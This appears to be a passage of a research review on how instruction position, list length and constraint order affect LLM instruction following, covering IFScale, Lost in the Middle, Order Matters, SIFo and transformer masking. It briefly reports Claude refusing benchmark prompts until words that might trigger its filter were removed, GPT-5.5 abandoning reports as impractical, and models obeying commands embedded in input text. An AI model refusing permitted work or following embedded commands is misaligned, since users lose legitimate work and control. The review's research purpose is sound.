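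The result for the fifth model, Llama 3 8B, is unclear. The text lists it among the models that show a recency effect, but Li and colleagues describe their plot for it as falling from the first position to the last.

Fitting many unrelated words into a sentence is hard for reasons besides prompt length. GPT-3.5 included every word in 98% of its answers when given three words, and in 13% when given 15. In IFScale, where models wrote a whole report, most models included all of the words when given ten. Position can only affect success when a model makes errors, and the sentence task led to errors with much shorter lists than IFScale did.

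### Newer models no longer fail at 500 words

The IFScale results cover models from 2024 and 2025. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports a May 2026 rerun. Three of the original models scored within 3 percentage points of their published success rates on short lists and within about 10 points on lists of 500 words. Newer models were near-perfect at 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits.

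DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave out words when lists reached around 750 words, and it missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Some failures had little to do with losing track of an instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway, with a note that the request was impractical. Claude refused many prompts until Arize removed words that might trigger its safety filter.

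Arize sells tools for monitoring AI applications and promotes them in the post, but it also published its code and data. The post gives no results by position, but a model that includes all 500 words has no gap between early and late ones, so the primacy effect that IFScale measured at this length has disappeared for the best models. It could return with lists of several thousand words. For instance, if a model worked through the list in order and ended its report partway, it would include more of the early words.

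These capacities do not apply to other kinds of instruction. In CSE, GPT-5.5 followed barely half of the constraints in twelve-item lists. Required words are among the easiest constraints to keep as lists grow, because the model only has to use each one once, whereas it has to keep track of a word count or a pattern of sentence lengths throughout the answer. Vasileva found that success rates fell about twice as fast for constraints on structure and ordering as for constraints on vocabulary.

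### Separating position from list length

Kutomanov designed a test in October 2026 that measures both effects at once. Each prompt contains a table of rules, each of which replaces one word with another, followed by a text of random words. The model must copy the text and make every replacement. The rules do not interact, and a program can compute the one correct answer. Every word that needs replacing counts as a separate check, which gave 642,430 checks from 2,958 prompts. Kutomanov shuffled the rules and tested one model, GPT-4o mini.

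He then fitted a statistical model that estimated separate effects for the position of a rule, the number of rules, the length of the text and other features of the task. Each effect is in logits, where the logit of a success rate *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This scale allows the same effect to apply to high and low success rates without the predicted rate going above 100% or below zero.

Position made almost no difference for the first eight rules, with a loss of no more than 0.04 logits. After that, the loss grew by a factor of about 1.7 each time the position doubled. Rules in positions 65 to 128 did worse than the first rule by 1.05 ± 0.12 logits. For a rule that the model would apply 95% of the time in first place, that loss lowers the rate to about 87%.

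The length of the list mattered more than a rule's position in it. Each doubling of the number of rules lowered the success rate on every rule, including the first, by about 0.43 logits. Going from one rule to a list of 65 to 128 lowered it by about 2.8 logits, enough to reduce a 95% success rate to 54%. The two effects are hard to separate completely, because a high position number can only occur in a long list, and the estimates assume that the effects add up.

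The late rules did worst even though they were closest to the text the model had to copy, which should have helped them. Distance therefore cannot explain this model's result. IFScale also found primacy in GPT-4o mini. With 50 required words, the conversion used for the table above gives about 73% for the first third and 58% for the last.

### Why the results disagree

Differences between models are only part of the explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed late instructions more reliably in MOSAIC, but early ones more reliably in IFScale at 100 and 250 words. The direction of the effect is therefore not fixed for a given model, and it is unsafe to assume that a result from one test will hold in another.

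List length explains much of the conflict. Kutomanov's curve is nearly flat for the first eight rules and then falls, which fits both the lack of a consistent trend in lists of up to 12 instructions and the primacy in lists of hundreds. MOSAIC's lists are between these two ranges in length, and its primacy results are hard to interpret because of the pooling. Its recency results remain unexplained. However, the curve comes from a single model released in 2024, and it may start to fall at a very different point for newer models.

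The kind of instruction matters too. A required word only has to appear once, so a model can work down the list as it writes. If it finishes the report before it finishes the list, the late words will be missing even if the model read them as well as the early ones. When given 500 required words, o3 wrote reports of only about 1,500 tokens, which left little room for anything else. IFScale does not record where in the report each word appears, so its results cannot confirm this explanation. A limit on sentence length works differently because it applies to every sentence, wherever the instruction appears in the list.

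Running out of room in the answer cannot explain all of the advantage of early instructions, though. In Kutomanov's test, the words to be replaced appear in random order, so an early rule is no more likely than a late one to apply near the start of the answer. Models still followed late rules in long lists less reliably.

The tests also lay out their prompts differently. MOSAIC puts the constraints in the system message and the product in the user message. CSE writes the constraints as running sentences, and IFScale numbers them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) comes closest to testing such differences. It varied the format of 10 to 160 rules and whether they were in the system message or the user message. Because this moves the list as a whole, it does not show whether layout changes the advantage of being first or last within the list.

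## The "lost in the middle" pattern and short instruction lists

Elder and colleagues looked for a drop in performance in the middle of their lists because a well-known experiment had found one in much longer prompts. Nelson Liu and six colleagues published that experiment in 2023 as *Lost in the Middle*, a title the 2025 paper on free recall reused. The 2023 experiment tested how well language models find one piece of information among many and did not test lists of instructions.

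### The 2023 experiments

The first task used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. The researchers mixed that passage with 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were passages on related subjects that did not contain the answer. The resulting prompts averaged about 1,500, 2,900 and 4,400 tokens, respectively. The researchers put the question at the end and changed only the position of the answering passage.

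With 20 passages, the models answered this share of questions correctly, to the nearest percentage point:

| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 57% | 54% | 55% | 63% |
| Claude 1.3 | 60% | 56% | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| MPT-30B Instruct | 54% | 52% | 52% | 53% | 56% |
| LongChat 13B | 69% | 57% | 55% | 53% | 55% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages and 88.3% when given only the passage containing the answer. With 20 passages and the answer in the tenth, it did slightly worse than with none. The other models fit the U-shaped curve less well. Claude and MPT lost only about 4 points between their best and worst positions, and LongChat mostly just did better when the answer came early.

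The second task replaced ordinary language with pairs of random identifiers. Each prompt held 75, 140 or 300 pairs, and the model had to return the partner of one identifier. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect wherever the pair stood. With 300 pairs, or about 15,000 tokens, the long-context version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position. With the same 300 pairs, it scored 100% when the requested identifier appeared before the pairs as well as after them. But putting the question both before and after the Wikipedia passages barely changed the results.

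Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models were relying on search results being in order of relevance. The curve remained U-shaped when they shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random, and when they replaced the related distractors with random passages. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was biased only toward the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions were biased toward both ends.

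### Which recent models still show it

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest repeat of the passage task, again with 20 documents and five positions, and with 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B. Most curves still had a shallow U-shape, and the two DeepSeek models' curves were flatter when the models reasoned before answering.

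The smallest gaps between positions are weak evidence of a position effect. At 80% accuracy, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points between the best and worst of five positions if each position had its own 500 questions. Li and colleagues used the same questions at every position, which makes the expected gap smaller but not zero. They also used random documents as distractors, which are easier to rule out than the related passages used in the 2023 study.

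Some models show no measurable dip in the middle when retrieving simple facts, even from very long inputs. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash retrieved all 26 facts he tested, at every position, from a document that nearly filled its context window. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports near-perfect extraction at every depth for the same model and for DeepSeek-V3.2. In that test, however, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy followed a pronounced U-shaped curve, and on questions that required an inference it fell to nearly 50% in the middle.

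The kind of text around a task can matter more than the task's position. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of other text. At 64,000 tokens, when the filler was other maths problems and their solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. When the filler was encyclopedia and news prose, it did 2 percentage points better in the middle than at the end.

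Newer models did better when the filler consisted of solved problems. At 64,000 tokens, three of the four models that Zhang and colleagues added later scored within 6 points of their end-position score when the problem was in the middle. But when the filler consisted of unanswered problems, all four scored 16 to 56 points lower in the middle than at the end, at every length. Each condition had only 50 problems, so only the large drops are reliable. Zhang and colleagues never put the problem at the start, so the results don't establish whether the curve is U-shaped.

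The errors suggest that models often solved the wrong problem. When the target problem was in the middle, 76% of the first five models' wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. In a prompt full of unanswered questions, the last position may indicate which one the user wants answered. The drop would then reflect confusion about the task rather than trouble reading the middle.

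Whether performance falls or rises in the middle depends on the task. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test with long documents, found the usual dip in the middle when models worked with single words or whole paragraphs. When they had to fill in a missing sentence, most did best in the middle, apparently by matching surface cues in the nearby text. In *Mixing Matters* (2026), which used ten documents, the models all did better at the end but differed at the start. Changing the prompt's layout changed the effect of position as much as changing the model family did.

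How full the context window is may explain some of the conflict. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested six open models on inputs that filled from 6% to 100% of their windows. They measured the dip from the accuracies at the first, middle and last positions (*F*, *M* and *L*):

dip = (*F* − *M*) + (*L* − *M*), or zero unless both differences are positive

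The dip was strongest in inputs that filled up to half of the model's context window. In longer inputs, the advantage at the start disappeared but the one at the end remained, so accuracy rose towards the end. The same model can therefore show a recency effect in a test that fills most of its window and a U-shaped curve in a shorter one. For questions that required reasoning, the curve was much flatter when the model could also retrieve the underlying fact, so most of the dip came from failures to find the information.

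Training can also reduce the effect. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Hunyuan-A13B during additional training on long texts. At first, the model assigned low probabilities to correct answers when the relevant text lay 30% to 80% of the way through the input. This weakness shrank substantially as training continued.

### From one passage to a list of instructions

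The 2023 result that models use the middle of a prompt poorly may not extend to lists of instructions. These lists are much shorter than the prompts in the experiments, and following instructions is a different task from retrieval. If the result does extend, models should follow the instructions in the middle of a list less reliably.

The tidal-power prompt is about 60 tokens long, and a list of 20 such instructions would be a few hundred. The shortest prompts in the 2023 passage task were about 1,500 tokens. At that length, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.8% with the answer in the first of ten passages, 61.2% in the fifth and 62.4% in the last. Position therefore had a large effect even in a fairly short prompt, but almost all of the advantage was in the first position. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) found no dip in the middle for 11 model configurations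 in ten-item prompts of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, although its test could have missed a small one. An exploratory test with 30 items suggested that a dip appears in longer prompts.

Lost-in-the-middle results remain a poor comparison for short instruction lists even when length is measured as a share of the context window. Veseli and colleagues found that the dip was deepest when the input filled 25% of the window for reasoning and 38% for retrieval, or about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens for a model with an 8,000-token window. A 300-token list fills 0.03% of a million-token window, far below the smallest share they tested.

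In retrieval, the model must select one item and ignore the rest, and it can fail by selecting the wrong one. A list of compatible instructions has no wrong item, because the model must follow them all. If a model gives extra weight to "no digits" when it should be keeping its sentences short, it is still meeting one of the user's requirements. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) makes a related point about tasks that require a model to combine all the items in its input and therefore have no distractors.

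A model that reads from left to right also has no information about which passage matters until it reaches the question. This may be why naming the identifier in advance helped so much in the second 2023 task. An instruction is relevant without a later question. However, unlike these retrieval tasks, a list of instructions requires the model to follow every item throughout the answer. This can make all the instructions harder to follow, including the first and last.

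A dip in the middle would also have different consequences for instruction lists than for retrieval. Moving the one useful passage to the front can raise retrieval accuracy, but moving an instruction out of the middle of a list pushes another one in. Suppose that a model follows five equally difficult instructions with success rates of 90%, 80%, 70%, 80% and 90% by position, and that its failures are independent. It will follow all five in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of its answers, whatever their order. Reordering helps only if some instructions are more important than others or lose less by being in the middle.

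Chance compliance can hide part of a dip. Just as GPT-3.5 Turbo could answer many questions without the passages, a model may write an article without digits when nobody has asked it to. Suppose it does so 60% of the time, and always complies when it uses the instruction. If it uses the instruction 90% of the time in first place and 70% in the middle, the compliance rates are 96% and 88%. A 20-point difference in use then appears as an 8-point difference in compliance. A tester can estimate the chance rate by running the same prompt without the instruction.

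Elder and colleagues found no neglect of instructions in the middle of a list, so the "lost in the middle" pattern could not explain why success falls as lists grow. They tested the analogy because longer lists have a larger share of their instructions between the first and last, with one of three in a list of three and eight of ten in a list of ten. If models followed these middle instructions less reliably, average success would fall with list length for that reason alone.

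### Instructions in very long inputs

Following instructions is more like retrieval when the instructions accompany a long document. The benchmark *LIFBench* (2024; ACL 2025) tests 20 models on 11 tasks with inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. In one task, the model returns the item at a given position in a long list. In another, it labels every document in a collection according to given rules. Programs score parts of each answer separately, such as its format, the number of items and their correctness.

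Scores fell as the inputs grew. GPT-4o scored 0.776 out of 1 with 4,000 tokens and 0.666 with 128,000, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.814 to 0.353. The instruction always came at the end of the prompt, after the long text, and only the amount of text it applied to changed, so the drop is not an effect of the instruction's position.

Longer inputs made GPT-4o much worse at finding the text an instruction referred to, but barely affected its ability to produce the requested format. Between the shortest inputs and the longest, at 128,000 tokens, its score for recognising the relevant parts of the input fell from 0.896 to 0.520, while its format score went from 0.683 to 0.693. A model can follow an instruction such as "use exactly three paragraphs" without searching the input. *LIFBench* therefore gives little reason to expect that a long document placed before this instruction would make the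 model ignore it. It cannot show what would happen if the instruction were in the middle of the document.

Other instructions in the text can distract the model, though. *LIFBench* filled some of its long lists partly with commands from a training dataset, because models had tended to obey these commands instead of doing the assigned task. As with the maths problems of Zhang and colleagues, the model has to work out which of several requests is meant for it. A user's own list of requirements does not normally create this ambiguity.

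Moving a whole list has had mixed effects. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, moving all 160 rules from the system message to the user message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash. For Claude Sonnet 5, the difference was not statistically significant. These results do not support a general rule that instructions work better near the end of the input.

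### What could cause a U-shape in a short list

Performance can follow a U-shaped curve across a whole prompt without following one within a list. If a 300-token list comes after a system message of several thousand tokens, every instruction in the list is near the end of the input, where the curve rises. The model would then follow the last instruction most reliably and the first least reliably. The first instruction would benefit from being near the start of the prompt only if little text came before it.

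A U-shape is still possible within a short list. SWE-IF, a test with five coding instructions, found one, but Zeng and colleagues found none when they measured how important each instruction's tokens were to the model's answer. The items in such a list are only a few dozen tokens apart, so a long stretch of text between them cannot explain any U-shape.

One possible cause is that the model reads in only one direction. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) reviews proofs that this favours early tokens, while connections that carry each token's own information forward favour late ones. Such a bias does not require a long input, but it would have to be strong enough to affect neighbouring instructions differently. Alternatively, models may have learned from human writing to treat the first and last items of a list as the most important. The test itself could also produce the pattern, if the easiest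 instructions happened to come first and last.

Two changes to a rotated test would help separate these causes. The tester could add neutral text between the instructions. If the dip appeared only as the gaps grew, distance would be responsible. The tester could also put a long neutral passage before the whole list. If the first instruction lost its advantage, the advantage would have come from being near the start of the prompt. If it kept the advantage, the cause would be its position as first in the list.

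## Hard instructions first or easy ones first

Rotating a list of instructions measures how position affects the average instruction. It averages over the arrangements, so it does not show which order works best for the whole list. Even if models follow early instructions much more reliably, one order may work no better than another.

Suppose a prompt has one hard instruction and one easy one. The model follows the hard one 50% of the time and the easy one 90% of the time when it comes first, and each rate drops by 10 percentage points when the instruction comes second. The rates for the hard and easy instructions are then 50% and 80% if the hard one comes first, and 40% and 90% if the easy one does. The average rate per instruction is 65% in both orders. The same is true of longer lists if instruction *j* succeeds in position *p* at a rate of *a*ⱼ + *b*ₚ, because the rates add up to Σ*a*ⱼ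 + Σ*b*ₚ and reordering changes neither sum.

Order affects the per-instruction rate only if coming late hurts some instructions more than others. If the hard instruction's rate drops 20 points when it comes second and the easy one's stays the same, the average is 70% with the hard one first and 60% with the easy one first. If some instructions do better early and others do better late, order can matter a great deal even when the average effect of position is zero.

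The all-instructions rate is more sensitive to order because it multiplies the rates for each instruction. In the example where both instructions lose 10 points, if failures are independent, the model follows both in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of answers with the hard one first and in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% with the easy one first.

### An index for the order of a list

*Order Matters* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do better when the hardest instructions come first. The researchers took 200 tasks from three public collections, combined each task with 10 sets of seven constraints, and arranged each set in 12 orders, which gave 24,000 prompts. They also ran a version with nine constraints. They drew the constraints from IFEval's 25 types and scored the answers with IFEval's programs.

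The researchers ranked the kinds of constraint by how often models failed them in these prompts. They then described each order by an index that compares it with the hardest-first order:

index = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

A pair of instructions is concordant if the harder one comes first and discordant if the easier one does. The index is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 when the instructions run from hardest to easiest, −1 when they run from easiest to hardest, and 0 when there are equal numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. For example, if A, B, C and D are four instructions ranked from hardest to easiest, the order A, C, B, D has five concordant pairs and one discordant pair (C and B), so its index is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

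The orders B, A, C, D and A, B, D, C also score 0.67. The index counts every swap equally, no matter how hard the swapped instructions are or how much they differ in difficulty. With seven instructions, 573 of the 5,040 possible orders have an index of −0.05. Zeng and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on three selections of these orders, and its per-instruction rate stayed between 55.5% and 56.9%. The average over 2,000 prompts is therefore stable, but two orders with the same index could give different results for a particular prompt.

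### Hardest first did better

The researchers tested six models in both single-turn generation and multi-turn editing. In the multi-turn version, the first message gave the task without any constraints, and only the final answer counted. The published figures for Llama 3 8B with seven constraints are the most detailed:

| Index | One prompt: per-instruction rate | One prompt: all-instructions rate | Multi-turn: per-instruction rate | Multi-turn: all-instructions rate |
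|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (easiest first) | 53.3% | 2.0% | 44.5% | 0.8% |
| −0.05 | 56.9% | 2.9% | 56.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.8 | 60.2% | 3.1% | 68.8% | 6.0% |
| 1 (hardest first) | 61.0% | 3.5% | 70.7% | 4.0% |

Putting the hardest constraints first raised the rate at which models followed each instruction by about 8 points in a single prompt and 26 points over several turns. When the easiest constraints came first, multi-turn editing did worse than a single prompt. The two methods were about equal with a mixed order, and multi-turn editing did better when the hardest constraints came first.

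Even with the best order, models met all seven constraints less than 7% of the time in both settings. In multi-turn editing, this all-instructions rate was highest at an index of 0.8 rather than 1.

The other models mostly showed the same preference in a single prompt, though to different degrees. The gap between the two extreme orders was about 5 points for Qwen2.5 7B, and Llama 3 70B showed a clear preference only with nine constraints. In multi-turn editing, every model gained roughly 10 points or more, and Llama 3 70B gained about 25. The remaining models were Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. All six date from 2024 or earlier, and four have 13 billion parameters or fewer.

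The 25-point effect, which led Vasileva to shuffle her constraints, comes from multi-turn editing. Her benchmark uses single prompts, where the comparable effect was 5 to 8 points for the two models with published figures.

Her shuffled lists would also rarely show even that much. A random shuffle puts seven constraints in exact hardest-first order once in 5,040 times, and about three-quarters of shuffles have an index between −0.33 and 0.33. Llama 3 8B's per-instruction rate in a single prompt changed by only about 3 points across that range. Vasileva did not compare orders by difficulty, so the weak position correlations in her test are compatible with a benefit from putting hard constraints first.

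Zeng and colleagues also tried the method on existing prompts, reordering the constraints from hardest to easiest in the IFEval prompts that had the most, and tested Llama 3 8B on them. The published table shows gains from 36.96% to 41.30% and from 70.07% to 72.99%. It appears to swap the two column headings, because the all-instructions rate cannot exceed the per-instruction rate when every prompt has the same number of constraints. The percentages fit a rise from 17 to 19 fully correct answers out of 46 and from 96 to 100 constraints met out of 137, and two more correct answers could easily be chance.

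### Which constraints gained

The gain differs widely between types of constraint. The table lists Llama 3 8B's success rates by type, in the order of difficulty used in the published version of the study. Types near the top come early in a hardest-first prompt and late in an easiest-first one.

| Type | Example | One prompt: easiest first | One prompt: hardest first | Multi-turn: easiest first | Multi-turn: hardest first |
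|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | at most 100 words | 28% | 30% | 63% | 44% |
| Punctuation | no commas | 23% | 53% | 54% | 70% |
| Language | answer only in Hindi | 28% | 67% | 64% | 71% |
| Letter case | all lowercase | 50% | 59% | 63% | 64% |
| Start or end | finish with a given phrase | 63% | 57% | 11% | 73% |
| Format | three bullet points | 71% | 78% | 22% | 81% |
| Keywords | include a given word | 69% | 77% | 58% | 85% |
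| Content | add a postscript | 81% | 75% | 17% | 87% |

Sorting these figures by whether an instruction type came early or late is this report's own reading, not the study's analysis. In a single prompt, most types did better early. Language scored 67% early and 28% late, and content scored 81% early and 75% late. Only format and keywords did better late.

In multi-turn editing, the pattern largely reversed. Content constraints succeeded 17% of the time when they came early and 87% when they came late. For length constraints, the rates were 44% and 63%. Language and punctuation constraints still did better early, while letter case barely changed.

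The difficulty ranking is less certain in the middle. Zeng and colleagues' February 2025 preprint and the version published in July give the same success rates, but the preprint ranks format and keywords as harder than letter case and start-or-end constraints, while the published version ranks them as easier. Both versions rank length, punctuation and language as the three hardest types and content as the easiest.

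In a single prompt, language and punctuation instructions contributed almost two-thirds of the net improvement but made up only about a seventh of the checks. The published percentages imply that each type accounts for about 1,000 of the 14,000 checks at each index value. Without these two types, hardest-first order would have raised the per-instruction rate by about 3 points instead of 8. In multi-turn editing, most of the improvement came from format, content and start-or-end constraints, which are relatively easy and were placed late.

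The same order may therefore have helped for two different reasons. In a single prompt, the model followed an instruction to use a particular language more often when it came early. In a conversation, an added postscript or closing phrase was more likely to remain if fewer revisions followed it. Zeng and colleagues did not score the intermediate drafts, so when an early request for a postscript failed, the model may have added the postscript and then dropped it in a later revision.

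These figures cannot isolate the effect of moving one type of constraint, because all the others moved at the same time. For instance, a late instruction to write everything in Hindi might lead the model to translate an English closing phrase it had already added. The model would break the closing-phrase instruction because of the one that came after it, and putting the closing-phrase instruction just before a different late instruction might have done no harm.

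Difficulty is also confounded with scope, meaning how much of the answer a constraint governs. The three hardest types mostly apply to the whole answer, while a postscript or a title affects only a small part of it, so putting the hardest constraints first also roughly meant putting the broadest first. CSE includes constraints that could separate the two, such as a sentence that correctly reports its own word count, which is hard but local, and a ban on digits, which is easy but applies throughout. Testing these in both orders would show whether difficulty or scope mattered.

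For an earlier experiment in *The SIFo Benchmark*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) wrote 20 prompts with six constraints each. Two constraints governed the whole answer, two governed more than a sentence, and two governed only a few words. The researchers ran all 720 orders of each prompt on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Success varied with position, but the best position differed between models and, within a model, between broad and narrow constraints. The results don't support a general rule of putting the broadest constraints first, although 20 prompts are a small sample of tasks, even with every order tested.

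A constraint's difficulty can also vary. In a single prompt with the hardest constraints first, Llama 3 8B followed language constraints more often than letter-case or start-or-end constraints, which are ranked as easier. In multi-turn editing with the easiest constraints first, content constraints were among the hardest to keep, despite being ranked as easy. A ranking made from single prompts may therefore be wrong for a conversation.

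### Does the model use early constraints more?

To explain the advantage of hardest-first order, Zeng and colleagues estimated how much each constraint influenced Llama 3 8B's answers. They defined the importance of a prompt token *x* for an answer token *y* as the fall in the probability of *y* when *x* is removed:

importance = *p*(*y* | all earlier tokens) − *p*(*y* | all earlier tokens except *x*)

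If the model writes "twelve" in the tidal-power article, for example, removing the word "digits" from the instruction "Do not use any digits" might make "twelve" less likely and "12" more likely. "Digits" would then have high importance for "twelve". Removing every prompt token in turn would take too much computation, so the researchers estimated the effect from a gradient, which measures how sensitive the output token's probability is to a small change in the prompt token's internal representation. They rescaled the results, added them over the tokens of each constraint and averaged them over the answer.

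Zeng and colleagues measured the importance of the constraints for 200 prompts in each of three orders. In the mixed order, constraints had similar importance in all positions. The constraints as a whole had the most importance in the hardest-first order. In single prompts, each type of constraint also had its highest importance in that order, except content and start-or-end, the two types whose success rates fell. They concluded that a model's accuracy on a type of constraint is strongly correlated with the attention the model pays to that type.

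The correlation does not show that greater importance causes greater success. The researchers calculated importance from the answers the model wrote, so success can itself raise the score. For example, nearly every word of an answer in Hindi depends on the instruction to use Hindi, while few words of an answer in English do. The instruction would therefore have a higher importance score when the model followed it, whatever had made the model comply.

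Order could also affect influence and compliance separately. A causal test would need to change one constraint's influence without moving the constraint, then check whether compliance changed. The gradient method measures influence on the output rather than the model's attention weights, so these results do not establish that attention is the mechanism.

### Instructions that depend on one another

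Sometimes the user cannot choose the order, because each instruction depends on the result of the one before. After their experiment with reordered constraints, Chen and colleagues built SIFo, a benchmark of 800 such tasks. In one kind of task, the model edits a passage step by step. In another, it keeps track of who may change a list. For example, Lucy gives Tom permission to add office supplies, Robert tries to add pens without permission, and Tom adds staplers. The model has to report the list after each step, and the correct final list contains the staplers but not the pens.

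The other two kinds of task are maths problems split into steps, and questions about a passage that the model has to revise as it answers. Across all four kinds, accuracy fell as the sequence went on. The share of tasks with a correct final answer varied widely:

| Task | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 42.5% | 34.0% |
| Questions and revisions | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| Maths | 91.5% | 92.5% |
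| Security rules | 77.0% | 82.0% |

This decline is not a position effect in the sense used for independent instructions. Suppose a model carries out each step correctly 90% of the time when the previous steps are right, and always fails after an error. It will succeed 90% of the time at the first step, 81% at the second and 73% at the third, even though the steps are equally hard and a step's place in the prompt has no effect of its own.

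Chen and colleagues treated a correct final answer as evidence that the model had followed every instruction, but models sometimes reach the correct answer despite a mistake. In the text-editing tasks, Llama 3 70B got the final answer right 18% of the time. Each task had at least three steps, so if the model had followed every step whenever its final answer was right, it would have averaged at least 0.54 steps per task before its first error. The reported average was 0.40, so it must have made mistakes in some of the tasks it answered correctly.

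Errors that carry forward don't fully explain why models fail on long sequences. *seqBench* (2025) gave models planning problems with solution paths of different lengths and recorded where each model made its first mistake. An error at the fifth step was much more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one, though four steps came before it in both. As with lists of independent constraints, models did worse even near the beginning when the whole task was longer.

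### Evidence from newer models

Later studies have tested related questions on newer models, but they have not repeated the comparison of constraints by difficulty. *SCHEDBench* (2026) gave models scheduling problems in ordinary language and changed only the order of the constraints. The median change in the rate of violated constraints was 4.5 percentage points. The change was 4.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 11.6 for Llama 4 Maverick, both larger than the variation between random seeds. Because these are absolute changes, they show that order still matters for some recent models, but not which order is better.

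Other experiments put several whole problems in one prompt. In *R-Horizon* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and a 32-billion-parameter model did better when hard problems came before easy ones, while a 7-billion-parameter model showed no significant benefit. *R-Horizon* suggests that the larger models spent more of their reasoning on the hard problems when those came first, but it did not test that explanation separately.

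*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) found smaller differences in exams of 5 to 20 questions. Under a fixed marking scheme, moving from easiest-first to hardest-first order changed the scores of five open models by between −0.3 and +3.3 points.

Separate problems are an imperfect analogy for constraints on one piece of writing. On an exam, order can change how a model divides its limited room, because a long answer to the first question may leave no room for the last. The ban on digits in the tidal-power article needs no separate answer, and the model has to follow it while meeting the other four requirements.

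## Why position could matter: masking, position encoding, training and attention dilution

Most of the language models in these experiments are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and updates it by mixing in information from other tokens. To set the proportions, the layer computes a score for each pair of tokens and turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function:

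weight of token *j* = e^(score of *j*) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens in view

Position can affect compliance only if the attention mechanism, or how the model has learned to use it, treats early and late instructions differently. Causal masking should favour early tokens, position encodings mostly favour recent ones, and training can favour either. Attention dilution occurs because attention weights always add up to 1, and it weakens all tokens alike.

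### Causal masking

Causal masking limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. In the tidal-power prompt, the vectors for "Use exactly three paragraphs" cannot contain anything about the closing question, but the vectors for "End with a question" can contain information from all four earlier instructions. Early tokens therefore feed into the computation for more tokens than later ones do.

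A model with three tokens and two layers shows the effect. Suppose that each token spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens in view. After the first layer, token 1 contains only itself, token 2 is half token 1 and half token 2, and token 3 is one third of each. In the second layer, token 3 averages these three mixtures, so its output draws on the original tokens as follows:

- token 1: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 61%
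- token 2: (0 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 28%
- token 3: (0 + 0 + 1/3) / 3 = 11%

The last token weights all three tokens equally in both layers, yet most of its output comes from the first token. A third layer raises the first token's share to 79%, and a fourth to 89%.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this happens even when attention is uneven, as long as the model's internal values stay within fixed bounds. In a model made only of attention layers, the influence of every token except the first shrinks exponentially as layers are added. This is because softmax can make an attention weight very small but never zero, so each token always gives some weight to every earlier one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) represents this as a graph with an arrow from each token to every token that can use it. The first token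 is the only "center node", the one with a path to all the others.

Wu and colleagues also tested the idea on small networks trained to find the right label among eight item-label pairs. The right pair appeared equally often in every position during training, but the networks were still biased towards early positions, and the bias was stronger in networks with more layers. The gap between the middle and last positions was much smaller than the gap between the first position and either of them.

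Masking is therefore a possible cause of the primacy in long lists of required words, but the shape of the curve is a problem. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* derives a formula for a long input and evenly spread attention. After *H* layers, the influence of a token that lies a fraction *x* of the way through the input is:

influence = (ln(1/*x*))^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!

With two layers, this gives 2.3 times the average influence at 10% of the way through, 0.69 times at the midpoint and 0.11 times at 90%. Influence falls fastest at the start, whereas compliance in Kutomanov's test was nearly flat over the first eight rules and fell only after that. The two curves could still be compatible if the model reliably applies any rule whose influence exceeds some threshold, but nobody has tested this.

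### How residual connections change the picture

Real transformers have residual connections, which means that each layer adds the result of attention to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. Some of the last token's own information therefore passes through every layer without being mixed. If each layer in the three-token example keeps half of the old vector and takes half from attention, the influence on the last token changes considerably:

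| Layers | Attention only: tokens 1, 2, 3 | With residual connections: tokens 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |
| 4 | 89%, 10%, 1% | 56%, 24%, 20% |

With residual connections, one layer produces recency, two or three produce a U-shape, and four produce primacy. The pattern also depends on how strongly attention changes the vectors.

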